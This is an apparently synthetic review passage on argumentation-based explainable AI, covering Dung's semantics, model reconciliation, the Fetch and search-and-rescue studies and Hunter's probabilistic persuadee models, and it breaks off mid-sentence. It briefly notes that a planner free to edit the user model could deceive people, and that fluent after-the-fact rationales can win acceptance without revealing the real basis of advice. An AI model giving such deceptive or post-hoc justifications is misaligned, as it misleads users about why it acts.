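# How argumentation-based explainable AI models the person it explains to

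## Background: arguments, explanation dialogues and user models

Explainable AI (XAI) is research that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to the people who use them or live with the results. In argumentation-based XAI, the system treats its decision as a claim, gives reasons for it and answers the person's objections. It usually chooses which reasons to give based on a user model, which represents what the person knows, believes or cares about. In much of the field, designers fix this model before the conversation starts, and it does not change in response to what the person says.

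Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, attribute the growth of XAI over the past decade to concerns about accountability, pressure from regulators and users' trust. Many familiar XAI tools give one statement per decision. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, score how much each input contributed to a single prediction. A hospital system might show a bar chart in which a patient's earlier admissions count for +0.78 towards a high risk of readmission, and give no explanation beyond the chart.

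### Why some researchers answer "why?" with a dialogue

People who work with such charts complain that they cannot ask follow-up questions. *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues, 2022) reports practitioners' views of current explanation tools. One respondent found it "extremely frustrating" to get a single explanation per prediction with no way to follow up on it. 24 of 26 disliked being unable to tell how accurate an explanation was, and several wanted something closer to a conversation.

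There is also an older argument, based on how people explain things to each other. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) traces it to the psychologist Lombrozo, who holds that explanations emerge from a conversation between two people, and to the computer scientist Miller, who holds that the explainer has to supply whatever the particular listener (called the user or explainee in many papers) needs to understand the causes of an event. A single message can be enough when the task is simple or the listener is in a hurry. In *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2024) expect a single message to fail when the listener's understanding of the task differs a good deal from the system's. Their example is a home robot that has lost its internet connection. It names an outdated app and an expired licence as the causes, but its owner still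 does not see how the two are related.

A system can hold a conversation without giving arguments. *Argumentative Dialogue As Basis For Human-AI Collaboration* (Berman, 2024) presents a chatbot that guesses from people's taste in music whether they are introverted. When asked why it guessed that someone is introverted, the chatbot gives a fact about that person, such as that they like high-energy music. If the user does not see the relevance, it adds the general rule that people who like high-energy music are statistically more likely to be introverted. In the same setting, TalkToModel, an earlier conversational system, would list energy and danceability as the two most important features. That answer leaves out whether the person likes high- or low-energy music and which preference is correlated with introversion, so the user has no definite claim to dispute.

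The demand for this kind of explanation is more certain than its benefit. Berman knew of no data showing that argumentation of this kind improves joint decisions by people and AI systems, and pointed to earlier studies in which explanations led people to rely too heavily on the AI or left their accuracy unchanged. According to *Explanation Navigator* (2026), evaluations of conversational systems have mostly measured whether users understand the underlying AI better, and less often whether they misread the explanation itself.

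### Arguments, attacks and argument graphs

The formal side of the field goes back to Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995), which gave a mathematical form to the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. An argumentation framework is a set of arguments together with a relation of attack, which holds when one argument counts against another. The framework can be drawn as an argument graph, with arguments as nodes and attacks as arrows.

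Suppose a travel assistant recommends a way of getting to a meeting.

- A, from the assistant: take the train.
- B, in the listener's mind: that line is often late.
- C, in the assistant's knowledge: the line was rebuilt and now runs on time.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. To find out which arguments survive, one needs an acceptability semantics, a formal rule that says which arguments in a graph stand once all attacks are counted. The most cautious of Dung's rules is the grounded semantics. It rests on the idea of defence: a set of arguments S defends an argument X if, for every argument that attacks X, S contains an argument that attacks the attacker. Write F(S) for everything that S defends. The rule starts from the empty set and applies F until the result stops changing:

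- F(∅) = {C}. Nothing attacks C, so C needs no defence. A and B both have attackers, and the empty set has nothing to answer them with.
- F({C}) = {A, C}. C attacks B, which was the only argument against A.
- F({A, C}) = {A, C}. Nothing further changes.

A and C are accepted and B is rejected. Without C, the same procedure gives F(∅) = {B} and then F({B}) = {B}, so B, the listener's doubt, is accepted and A, the recommendation, is rejected. C affects A only through its effect on B.

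Other semantics can accept arguments that the grounded semantics does not, for example when two arguments attack each other. In Dung's example, one argument concludes that Richard Nixon is a pacifist because he is a Quaker, and the other concludes that he is not because he is a Republican. The grounded semantics accepts neither argument. The preferred semantics selects the largest sets of arguments that contain no internal conflict and defend all their members. Here there are two such sets, one for each view of Nixon. On the train graph, both semantics accept A and C.

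Such graphs are useful for explanation partly because a listener can change the outcome by adding to them. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends a drug because the symptoms match a condition and the drug treats that condition well. A physician adds that this patient has a contraindication, which attacks the argument about treatment. The system then recomputes which arguments stand, and this may reverse the recommendation.

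### What goes inside an argument

In Dung's theory of abstract argumentation, an argument is a node without content, and only the attacks between arguments matter. This keeps the mathematics simple, but a system that has to talk to someone needs access to the content of its arguments. It must also be able to build new arguments in reply to objections that its designers did not list. Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues give this as their reason for using structured arguments, in which the content is explicit.

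A structured argument of the deductive kind is a pair ⟨Φ, φ⟩, where Φ is a set of premises and φ is a claim. The pair has to meet three conditions:

- the premises entail the claim, meaning that the claim is true whenever they all are;
- the premises are consistent, since contradictory premises would entail anything at all;
- the premises are minimal, so that no smaller selection from them would already entail the claim.

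The train example fits this format with four basic statements: *t* means "take the train", *p* means "the train will get you there on time", *l* means "the line is often late" and *r* means "the line was rebuilt and now runs on time". An arrow means "if … then" and ¬ means "not".

- A = ⟨{*p*, *p* → *t*}, *t*⟩
- B = ⟨{*l*, *l* → ¬*p*}, ¬*p*⟩
- C = ⟨{*r*, *r* → ¬*l*}, ¬*l*⟩

Adding "the station has a café" to the premises of A would break minimality, because the claim follows without it. The contents of the arguments now determine the attacks, so the attacks no longer need to be stipulated. The tutorial *Constructing argument graphs with deductive arguments* defines a counterargument as an argument whose claim contradicts the premises of its target. The claim of B contradicts *p*, a premise of A, and the claim of C contradicts *l*, a premise of B, which gives the same two arrows as before.

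Definitions of attack vary, and the choice affects which arguments are accepted. In *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*, Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2025) count two arguments as attacking each other whenever their premises cannot all be true together. Attacks are therefore mutual, so A also attacks B, and B also attacks C. Because every argument has an attacker, the grounded semantics accepts none of them, while the preferred semantics allows either {A, C} or {B}. The paper's diagrams use the order of speaking to give each attack a direction, with arrows running from later arguments to earlier ones. The paper also attaches probabilities to arguments, so a listener can find C more or less convincing rather than only accept or reject it.

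Structure also matters for the user model. With only a list of the listener's arguments, the assistant can expect B only if B is on the list, but if it represents the listener as holding *l* and *l* → ¬*p*, it can construct B before the listener says anything.

### Types of dialogue

People exchange arguments for different purposes. The usual classification of these dialogues comes from a 1995 book by Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, which sorts them by their starting situation, their overall goal and the participants' individual aims. *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity* (Walton and Macagno, 2007) lists the book's six basic types. Negotiation, deliberation about what to do, and eristic dialogue (quarrelling) matter less here than the three that deal with what people believe.

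| Type | Starting situation | Goal of the dialogue | With the travel assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Conflicting points of view | Resolve the conflict by argument | The listener prefers to drive; the assistant argues for the train |
| Information-seeking | One party lacks information | Spread knowledge | The listener asks when the train leaves |
| Inquiry | Nobody knows the answer | Reach a shared, proven answer | Both try to work out whether Sunday repairs will close the line |

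These types are norms for assessing a conversation, and real conversations mix them. Walton and Macagno describe a house owner and a builder haggling over the depth of the foundations. When they reach deadlock, the owner asks about the safety standards for that soil, and the negotiation turns for a while into information-seeking.

Choosing a type of dialogue takes some idea of what the other party believes. Cogan, Parsons and McBurney (2005), in *What Kind of Argument Are We Going to Have Today?*, point out that the conditions in the classification refer to what both participants actually believe, which neither of them can inspect. A software agent that wants to know whether a statement is true should ask the other party when that party knows the answer, and otherwise propose a joint inquiry, but it can choose between them only by its own belief about the other's beliefs. The persuasion protocol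 they discuss applies when the agent believes a statement, wants the other party to believe it, and believes that the other party does not yet do so. The last condition is a very small user model, because it is also a belief about the other party's beliefs.

### Explaining is not persuading

Explanation is not one of the six dialogue types. Teaching is perhaps the closest to it, and Walton and Macagno list teaching as a form of information-seeking. But in the information-seeking protocol that Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues use for comparison, the listener can ask for reasons and accept them but cannot offer a counterargument.

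Walton (2004), in *A new dialectical theory of explanation*, separates explanation from argument by the listener's attitude to the statement in question. If the listener doubts the statement, the reasons given for it are an argument, meant to remove the doubt. If the listener already accepts it but doesn't understand it, the reasons are an explanation, meant to transfer understanding. "Cows can digest grass because they have a long digestive system with the right enzymes" is an explanation because nobody doubts that cows digest grass. Walton concedes that the test leaves many real passages undecided.

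The wording of a question often doesn't show whether it is a challenge or a request for explanation. In *Combining Explanation and Argumentation in Dialogue*, Bex and Walton (2011) discuss a conversation in which Allen wants the city to preserve its old warehouses because they are architecturally valuable. Beth asks why they are so valuable. Allen replies that the older buildings give the town its character, which would work as an answer whether Beth is challenging his claim or trying to understand it. Only the context of the dialogue can show which she is doing. "Why the train?" is similarly ambiguous. It is a challenge if the listener believes B, and C answers it, but a listener who has already bought the ticket may just be curious about how the assistant reached its choice.

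*Understanding Arguments and Explanations* (2006) observes that an explanation can meet with questions and challenges but does not need a disagreement to get started. Persuasion succeeds when the listener accepts A, whereas explanation succeeds when the listener sees why the assistant recommended the train, even if they then take the car. Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues built this criterion into their dialogue system, DR-Arg, where the listener closes the conversation with a move called "understand" and never has to agree.

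A designer who confuses the two aims may mistake acceptance for understanding. Suppose the assistant chose the train because it was the cheapest option. C would still answer the objection about delays and could well persuade the listener, but it wouldn't explain how the assistant chose. Mathur and Desai describe a similar case, in which a language-model travel planner justifies a destination to a traveller, David, on the grounds that he has a child with him and likes the outdoors. David is satisfied, but he can't tell whether those facts shaped the recommendation or the planner put the reason together afterwards. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, warn more generally that a fluent rationale may raise acceptance without identifying the real basis of the advice.

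### User models and the argument nobody gives

Persuading and explaining both require an estimate of what the listener knows or believes. Walton's account draws on older work on expert systems, programs that answer questions from a store of specialist knowledge. The simplest explanation such a program can give is a trace, the chain of inferences that led to its answer, which may mean little to a non-expert. A "deep" explanation also draws on what the user knows, so the program has to work out what that is. Walton considers deep explanations the closest to the purpose of explanation and the hardest to model.

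A user model may record what the listener knows, such as whether they have heard that the line was rebuilt. Model reconciliation, a family of methods that explain a decision by telling the listener how their assumed knowledge differs from the system's, depends on such a record. A user model may also record how likely the listener thinks an argument such as B is to be right, as a number from 0 to 1. It can include the listener's concerns, since two travellers who agree about every fact can still differ because one worries about money and the other about arriving late. It can also include expertise, which affects which words and how much detail the listener can use. Mirsky and colleagues add that a useful model must track whose belief it represents, what evidence supports it and whether it is still current.

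Tang and colleagues state that most existing work in argumentation-based XAI assumes a "static, deterministic" model of the user, meaning one that does not change during the dialogue and carries no degrees of certainty. They object that people hold beliefs with varying confidence and at different levels of detail, and that these beliefs shift during a conversation. They make this claim about existing work while introducing their own alternative, a system called Persona that revises its estimate of the listener as arguments are exchanged, and they support it with examples rather than a count of published systems. The claim is also limited to explanation. They acknowledge that in research on persuasion, Anthony Hunter and others had been working with probabilistic and changing models of the listener for about a decade.

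The train example shows how a fixed user model can fail. Suppose the designers assumed that the listener has no view about delays. The graph that the assistant attributes to the listener then contains only A. Nothing attacks A, so it stands, and the assistant has no reason to add anything. In the listener's actual graph, B attacks A, so B stands and A falls. Only C would restore A, but the assistant never gives it because the objection that C answers is missing from the user model. As a result, the listener drives, even though every step of the assistant's calculation is correct.

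If a listener says B aloud, the system may be able to recover, provided its dialogue protocol (the rules about who may say what and when) lets it respond. Many listeners will not say it. In a scenario Mathur and Desai based on studies of older adults, Margaret, who is 72, asks her medication app what worried it. It replies with a count of fatigue reports, her average blood pressure and a "medication adherence score" of 61%. She reads this twice, puts the phone down and does not mention it at her next appointment. The app could have used weeks of earlier conversations to estimate what she would understand, but it did not.

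## Explanations computed from a fixed user model

Programs have adapted their output to an assumed listener since the late 1970s. Elaine Rich's Grundy (1979) recommended novels. It asked people to describe themselves in a few words. Each word could trigger a stereotype, a bundle of traits that tend to occur together, which the program used to infer tastes the person had never mentioned. Grundy could revise these guesses when a reader rejected a book. Cécile Paris (1988) worked on descriptions of devices such as telephones. She noticed that encyclopedias for adults mostly listed an object's parts, while those for children traced how it worked. Unlike Grundy, her program TAILOR took the person's expertise as given. It listed parts for experts, traced how the device worked for novices, and mixed the two for people in between.

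Model reconciliation also takes the listener's knowledge as given, but records it in much more detail. The system has its own knowledge base and a second one representing what the listener knows. It looks for the smallest set of changes to the listener's knowledge base that would make the system's decision follow from it.

### The planning form

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method in AI planning, where a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Earlier planners had mostly explained their plans from their own knowledge alone, which the paper calls a soliloquy.

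Their example is a mobile robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Its task is to carry a block to another place, and its plan has four steps: pick up the block, tuck, move, put the block down. A person who knows nothing about tucking expects three steps and finds the second one pointless. The robot's knowledge differs from the person's in three places:

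- moving requires a tucked arm;
- moving requires a lowered torso;
- tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

The robot needs to mention only the first, because once the person accepts it, the four-step plan is optimal in their own model too.

In symbols, let *K* be the system's description of the task, *U* the user model and π the plan. Write cost(π, *U*) for what the plan would cost if *U* were right, and count the cost as infinite if the plan would not work at all. An explanation is a set of single edits to *U*. Each edit has to bring *U* closer to *K*, either by adding something that *K* contains or by deleting something that *K* lacks. If *U*′ is the user model after the edits, the explanation is complete when

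cost(π, *U*′) = the lowest cost of any plan in *U*′.

A complete explanation therefore shows that the plan works and that it beats every alternative the listener might have had in mind. The rule about edits restricts the system to statements that are true according to *K*. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a planner without this rule could deceive people.

They distinguish four kinds of explanation:

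| Kind | What the system tells the listener | Is the plan the best one in *U*′? | Does it stay the best if the listener learns more of *K*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | Every difference that concerns an action in the plan | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Model patch | Every difference between *K* and *U* | Yes | Yes |
| Minimally complete | The smallest set of edits that makes the plan the best one | Yes | Not guaranteed |
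| Minimally monotonic | The smallest set of edits that makes the plan the best one for good | Yes | Yes |

The last column matters when people and robots work together for a long time. Suppose the person later discovers that moving requires a lowered torso, but still doesn't know that tucking lowers it. They will now expect a separate crouching step, and the robot's plan will look wrong again. To prevent this, the robot would have had to explain at the start both that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking lowers it.

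To find a minimally complete explanation, the program tries sets of edits in order of size and checks whether each set makes the plan optimal. In a block-stacking test with ten differences between *K* and *U*, two or three edits were enough. The search slows down as the number of differences grows. On one problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

No people took part in these tests. The researchers made each user model by deleting random pieces of *K*, so they knew exactly what the imaginary listener lacked. They acknowledge that a robot cannot directly access a person's knowledge and would have to learn it, but they set that problem aside to focus on computing explanations. They also assume that the listener can work out the best plan as well as the planner can.

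### The logic-based form

Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh (2020), in *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation*, extend the method from plans to any decision that follows logically from a knowledge base. *K* and *U* are now sets of statements, and φ is the decision. At the start, *K* entails φ but *U* does not. The explanation is the smallest set *E* of statements from *K* such that *U* ∪ *E* entails φ.

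The travel assistant fits this form if the earlier statement *r*, "the line was rebuilt and now runs on time", is split into a fact and a rule:

- *b*: the line was rebuilt;
- *b* → *p*: if the line was rebuilt, the train will get you there on time;
- *p* → *t*: if the train will get you there on time, take it.

The assistant's *K* contains all three. Suppose the user model contains the two rules, so that *U* = {*b* → *p*, *p* → *t*}. Adding *b* to *U* yields *p*, which yields *t*. The smallest explanation is {*b*}, so the assistant says "The line was rebuilt."

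For a listener who lacks the rule about rebuilt lines as well, *U* = {*p* → *t*}. The algorithm finds the explanation by collecting reasons why shorter ones fail:

1. It first tries saying nothing. *U* alone does not entail *t*, so the algorithm looks for a minimal set of statements in *K* without which *t* cannot follow. It finds {*b*}. Any explanation that works must include something from this set.
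2. It tries {*b*}. *t* still does not follow, and the next blocking set is {*b* → *p*}.
3. The smallest set that contains something from both blocking sets is {*b*, *b* → *p*}. Adding it to *U* yields *t*, and the search ends.

This is faster than the original search when the two knowledge bases are far apart. In one series of tests, the user models were again damaged copies of *K*, with several preconditions and effects deleted from every action. The 2017 program reached the 1,500-second limit on all twelve problems, while the new one took between 0.2 and 137 seconds.

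The smallest explanation may still be too long to use. For one problem from a competition for logic solvers, a problem never meant for human readers, it contained 708 statements. Several explanations may also tie for smallest. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), people value explanations differently even when the theory treats them as equivalent, so the number of statements is not enough to decide which one to give.

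Other researchers have applied the method to new kinds of questions. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, uses it to explain why a task has no solution in systems that combine discrete steps with continuous quantities such as water levels. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (2025) uses it to explain what would have had to happen differently, including when the listener holds false beliefs.

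### When the user model is wrong about a rule

Suppose the assistant's user model contains *b* → *p*, but the actual listener has never connected rebuilding with punctuality. The assistant computes {*b*} and says "The line was rebuilt." In the user model, *t* now follows, so the assistant treats the explanation as complete. The listener has only *b* and *p* → *t*, so they can't derive *t* and may not see how the rebuilding relates to their meeting.

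The algorithm would have found the right explanation, {*b*, *b* → *p*}, if it had started from the right *U*. It cannot detect the mistake because its test for success compares *K* with the updated *U* and does not use the listener's reaction. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes the process as beginning with the question "Why plan π?", which a listener could ask whether or not they knew the rule.

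### When a new fact contradicts an assumed belief

So far the listener has only lacked information, but the user model may also contain *l* and *l* → ¬*p*, the premises of the earlier objection that the line is often late. Adding *b* then gives both *p* and ¬*p*. This contradiction would entail *t*, but only because a contradiction entails every statement, including "don't take the train".

The system therefore has to remove something. Vasileiou, Yeoh and Son (2020), in *On the Relationship Between KR Approaches for Explainable Planning*, define the updated user model as

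*U*′ = (*U* ∪ *E*) \ γ,

where γ is a set of the listener's old statements whose removal restores consistency. They would prefer γ to be small but do not require it. The hitting-set algorithm handles the conflict before it starts its search, by removing from *U* a minimal set of statements that clash with *K*.

In the train example, removing either *l* or *l* → ¬*p* is enough. A listener who gives up *l* now thinks the line is punctual, while one who gives up *l* → ¬*p* still thinks it is often late but expects to arrive on time anyway. The logic does not determine which one the listener will give up. The explanation that the algorithm returns also leaves out the removal. The assistant deletes "the line is often late" from its user model, says "The line was rebuilt" and relies on the listener to make the same correction. In the planning form, a deletion counts as an edit, so the system would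 have to tell the listener that the old belief was false.

Most work on model reconciliation changes the user model as little as possible. *Human-Aware Belief Revision* (Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2024) tested whether people revise their beliefs the same way. Participants read statements such as "If people are worried, then they find it difficult to concentrate" and "Alice was worried", and then learned that Alice had not found it difficult to concentrate. The smallest repair is to conclude that Alice wasn't worried, because giving up the general rule would also remove conclusions about everyone else.

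In the first experiment, 62 people explained the inconsistencies in their own words. Of the 499 explanations that the researchers could classify, 83% cast doubt on a rule, for instance by saying that some worried people have good ways of coping. In the second experiment, 60 people received explanations of this kind from a source described as trustworthy, and said which statements they would keep, discard or alter. Of 313 responses, 92% went beyond the smallest repair needed to remove the inconsistency, and people changed 1.88 beliefs on average.

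The study's design and scoring partly explain the second figure. The explanations pointed to exceptions to the rule, so it was natural to revise the rule, and the researchers counted a changed rule as a larger revision even when it was the only change. But an average of nearly two changes is still hard to reconcile with a user model that alters only one belief. Even if such a model were accurate at first, it could be wrong after the first explanation.

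### One explanation for a whole set of user models

*Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) presents a method for cases where the system is unsure what the user knows. The system keeps a set of candidate user models *U*₁, …, *U*ₙ and looks for a conformant explanation, one that works for all of them. In the logical notation, this is a set *E* such that *U*ᵢ ∪ *E* ⊨ φ for every *i*.

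The price is length. These are four listeners the travel assistant might be talking to:

| What the listener already knows | Smallest explanation for this listener alone | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Both rules, but not that the line was rebuilt | *b* | 1 |
| That the line was rebuilt, and *p* → *t*, but not that rebuilt lines run on time | *b* → *p* | 1 |
| Only *p* → *t* | *b*, *b* → *p* | 2 |
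| None of the three statements | *b*, *b* → *p*, *p* → *t* | 3 |

If the assistant can't tell the first listener from the second, it has to say "The line was rebuilt, and rebuilt lines run on time." Each of them needed only half of that and already knew the other half. The same explanation also works for the third listener. If the listener might also be the fourth, the assistant has to give its entire argument to everyone. In a real planning problem with dozens of relevant facts, that would come close to a model patch, the long explanation that the search for a minimal one was meant to avoid.

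Sreedharan and colleagues reduce the redundancy with conditional explanations, in which the system asks the listener questions and uses the answers to decide what to say next. The assistant might ask "Did you know that rebuilt lines run on time?" and leave out the rule if the answer is yes. This shortens the message but adds a turn to the conversation.

A conformant explanation can also serve several people at once, such as a team whose members know different things. But it is guaranteed to work only for the user models in the set, so an objection that none of them contains goes unanswered.

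### What user studies found

In a second paper, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) report two studies of how people give and receive such explanations. They knew of no earlier evaluation of these algorithms with people. The studies used a simulated search-and-rescue mission in which a robot moves through a damaged building while a commander outside follows it on an old map. The map shows some blocked corridors as open and some open ones as blocked.

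In the first study, 22 people took the robot's place and each justified 12 routes by marking corrections on a teammate's faulty map. Twelve were told only to make sure that the route was correct and the best available, and they tended to mark every difference between the maps. The other ten were also told to use as little information as possible, and most of them produced minimally complete explanations. So people can give the short explanations that the algorithms are designed to produce, but in this study they did so mainly when asked.

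Participants agreed more strongly that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added written notes, and some compared the route's cost with that of the obvious alternatives. Others left out corrections that the teammate could infer from watching the robot. For example, if the robot drives through a corridor marked as blocked, the teammate can tell that the corridor is clear.

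In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether each of 12 routes was the best one or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for each explanation they requested. The great majority of those who asked for an explanation then judged the route correctly. They also recognised when a plan patch had shown only that a route was workable. Most found the explanations helpful and easy to understand.

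These results support the form of the explanations more than they support the user models behind them. The accuracy figures cover only people who asked for an explanation, so they do not show how well the same people would have judged without one. The user model was also correct by design, since the robot knew which map each participant was looking at. Chakraborti and colleagues state that they consider only known models. The study therefore does not test what happens when the robot is wrong about a participant's map, the kind of mistake that causes the failure in the train example.

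The second study also measured the cost of avoiding explanations. A robot can choose the route that the commander already expects, even if it is a poor one:

| Route | Average length of the explanation (corrections) | Average cost of the route |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| Best according to the commander's map | 0 | 16 |

The expected route had almost three times the plan cost of the robot's best one. Participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the route was the best on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and partly to the effort of finding the best route by eye. That effort counts against the assumption that a listener with the right facts will see what follows from them.

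### Relaxing the assumption of a known listener

Vasileiou and colleagues built DR-Arg partly to avoid assuming a user model. *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2024) replaces the assumed model with probabilities that change during the dialogue. Robotics researchers have instead inferred only the part of the user model that is relevant to the question.

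Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, work with a robot arm mounted on a wheelchair for people with motor impairments. Such users can't be expected to list everything they believe about their kitchen. But when someone asks "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?", the question itself suggests a belief, namely that the robot knows there is a cup. A large language model picks out the action and the object from the question and compares them with the robot's records in a fixed order:

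1. Does the robot know this kind of object? If not, that is the explanation.
2. Is the action in fact possible right now? If so, there is no disagreement to explain, and the robot says that it can do it.
3. Has the robot located the object in the room? If not, it says so.
4. Does an unmet condition block the action, such as a closed door? If so, the robot names the condition. Otherwise it says that it has not learned the action.

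The user can also correct the robot, since here either one may be mistaken. If the robot claims that the microwave is closed, the user can reply "But the microwave is open!", and the robot changes its record. The 2017 method never revised *K*, because it treated the system's knowledge as the standard.

Besch and colleagues tested the method on 40 recorded situations, running each three times. It explained missing objects correctly every time and unmet conditions 79% of the time, and 78% of its suggestions for recovering from a failure were right. Many of the errors came from names in the robot's records. For example, one cabinet was stored under its IKEA product name, and the language model sometimes took it for an IKEA bag. Adding a glossary of unusual names raised the score for unmet conditions to 92%. Each score is the average of grades given by one of the researchers and by the same language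 model that had produced the answers, and the two agreed closely. The scores measure whether the explanations were correct, and a study of whether users find them helpful has yet to be done.

This approach depends on how much the user's question reveals. The travel assistant would learn about *l* from "Why the train, when that line is always late?", but it would learn almost nothing from "Why the train?" and would have to guess again.

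Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, propose a way to catch mistakes that the person does not mention. The robot and the person each have a way of acting and an expectation of how the other will act. Write *d* for the distance between an expectation and the actual behaviour. The two exchange facts in order to minimise

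*d*(what the person expects of the robot, what the robot does) + *d*(what the robot expects of the person, what the person does),

and they stop when both distances are below a threshold. Earlier model reconciliation worked only on the first distance. The second one tests the robot's picture of the person against the person's behaviour.

A conversation starts when the person interrupts or when the robot sees them do something it did not expect. In the second case, the robot describes what it expected and what it saw, and asks about the difference. A language model then identifies the missing fact and whether the person or the robot lacked it. If the person lacked it, the robot states it and asks them to repeat it in their own words. With this procedure, if a traveller heard "The line was rebuilt" and then walked to the car, the assistant would ask about it and could find the missing rule.

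Moorman and colleagues plan to test the method by having people organise a dinner party with a robot. Each side will start with correct but incomplete information, and the researchers will count how many facts the two sides still don't share after each exchange. The paper has no results from this experiment yet.

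## Updating beliefs about the listener after each argument

Model reconciliation represents the listener as a set of statements that they either hold or lack. Research on persuasion has developed a graded user model, which records how strongly the listener believes each argument and changes after every move in the dialogue. Anthony Hunter set out its basic form in 2015, in *Modelling the Persuadee in Asymmetric Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*. He had in mind software that encourages people to eat better, drink less or exercise more. In the dialogues he studied, only the system presents arguments, so it has to anticipate the listener's objections. Its goal is to make the listener believe a particular argument, but an explanation system could track beliefs the same way.

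### Belief as a probability over sets of arguments

In the train graph, B (the line is often late) attacks A (take the train), and C (the line was rebuilt) attacks B. A listener could accept any combination of the three, which gives eight possible sets, from the empty set to {A, B, C}. The user model *P* assigns each set a probability, and the eight probabilities add up to 1. The listener's belief in an argument is the total probability of the sets that contain it:

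*P*(A) = the sum of *P*(*X*) over all sets *X* that contain A.

A value above 0.5 means the listener believes the argument to some degree, a value below 0.5 means they disbelieve it, and 0.5 means neither. The value covers both whether the listener thinks the premises are true and whether they think the claim follows from them.

Hunter links these numbers to the argument graph with a condition called rationality. If X attacks Y and *P*(X) > 0.5, then *P*(Y) ≤ 0.5, so a rational listener cannot believe both an argument and an attack on it. This condition is much weaker than Dung's semantics. The grounded semantics accepts A and C, but a listener who disbelieves all three arguments is still rational. Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, show that the condition corresponds to the most basic requirement in Dung's theory, that no two arguments in an acceptable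 set conflict.

The weaker condition suits the purpose. *Comfort or safety?*, a later paper from the same line of work, explains that acceptability semantics specify which arguments ought to win, while a persuasion system needs to predict how people will behave. At the end of a dialogue, its system therefore asks the listener how far they believe the goal argument, rather than computing whether it stands.

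When a model assigns a probability to every set of arguments, each added argument doubles the number of probabilities to store, from 8 for three arguments to more than a million for 20. In *Polynomial-time Updates of Epistemic States in a Fragment of Probabilistic Epistemic Argumentation*, Potyka, Polberg and Hunter (2019) identify this growth as a bottleneck for modelling a listener. They describe a restricted version of the approach in which update time grows only polynomially.

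### How one argument changes the numbers

When the system asserts an argument, it moves probability from the sets that lack the argument to the sets that contain it. Hunter's refinement function does this with a parameter *k* between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the probability moves. To raise belief in A:

- every set without A keeps the share 1 − *k* of its probability;
- the remaining share *k* goes to the same set with A added.

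Raising belief in A gives *P*′(A) = *P*(A) + *k*(1 − *P*(A)). To lower belief in A, the system moves probability in the opposite direction, so *P*′(A) = (1 − *k*)*P*(A).

Suppose the user model also contains an argument D, "the station is close to the meeting", which doesn't conflict with A. If the system asserts A, the probabilities change as follows:

| Arguments the listener accepts | Before | After, with *k* = 1 | After, with *k* = 0.75 |
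|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.675 |
| only A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.275 |
| only D | 0.1 | 0 | 0.025 |
| neither | 0.1 | 0 | 0.025 |

Belief in A starts at 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. It rises to 1 with *k* = 1 and to 0.95 with *k* = 0.75. Belief in D stays at 0.7 because each transfer leaves D unchanged.

### Four update rules

The refinement function changes one argument at a time. The system also needs an update rule that determines which arguments to change, and by how much, when it makes a move. Hunter defines four:

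| Rule | The argument the system asserts | Arguments in conflict with it |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | The listener becomes certain of it | No change |
| Trusting | The listener becomes certain of it | The listener drops them |
| Strict | The listener becomes certain of it, but only if they believe no argument that attacks it | The listener drops them under the same condition; otherwise nothing changes |
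| Ambivalent | The listener shifts towards it without becoming certain | The listener shifts away from them without ruling them out |

Suppose the listener is certain that the line is often late and undecided about the train, so that *P*(B) = 1 and *P*(A) = 0.5. They don't yet believe C. The sets {A, B} and {B} each have a probability of 0.5. This state is rational, since *P*(B) is above 0.5 and *P*(A) is not. The system now asserts A.

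The naive rule moves all the probability to {A, B}. The listener is then certain of both the recommendation and the objection to it, which violates the rationality condition.

Under the trusting rule, the system first removes B, which leaves {A} and the empty set with a probability of 0.5 each. It then adds A, which gives {A} a probability of 1. In this model, hearing the recommendation is enough to make the listener believe it and drop their objection, so *P*(A) = 1 and *P*(B) = 0.

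Under the strict rule, nothing changes. The listener believes B, B attacks A, and repeating the recommendation doesn't answer the objection.

Both the trusting and the strict result satisfy rationality, so that condition doesn't determine which rule is right. Hunter distinguishes the rules by their properties, such as whether the listener always believes an argument after hearing it. He treats these properties as assumptions about the user rather than standards every good rule must meet. A patient may believe a doctor's claim but doubt the same claim from an app, so the designer has to decide which kind of listener to assume.

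### Choosing what to say

The system uses the rule to look ahead. It runs through the sequences of moves open to it, applies the update rule to each, and calculates how good the result would be. It then chooses the sequence with the highest expected utility. If a listener who believes A is worth +1 and one who doesn't is worth −1, then

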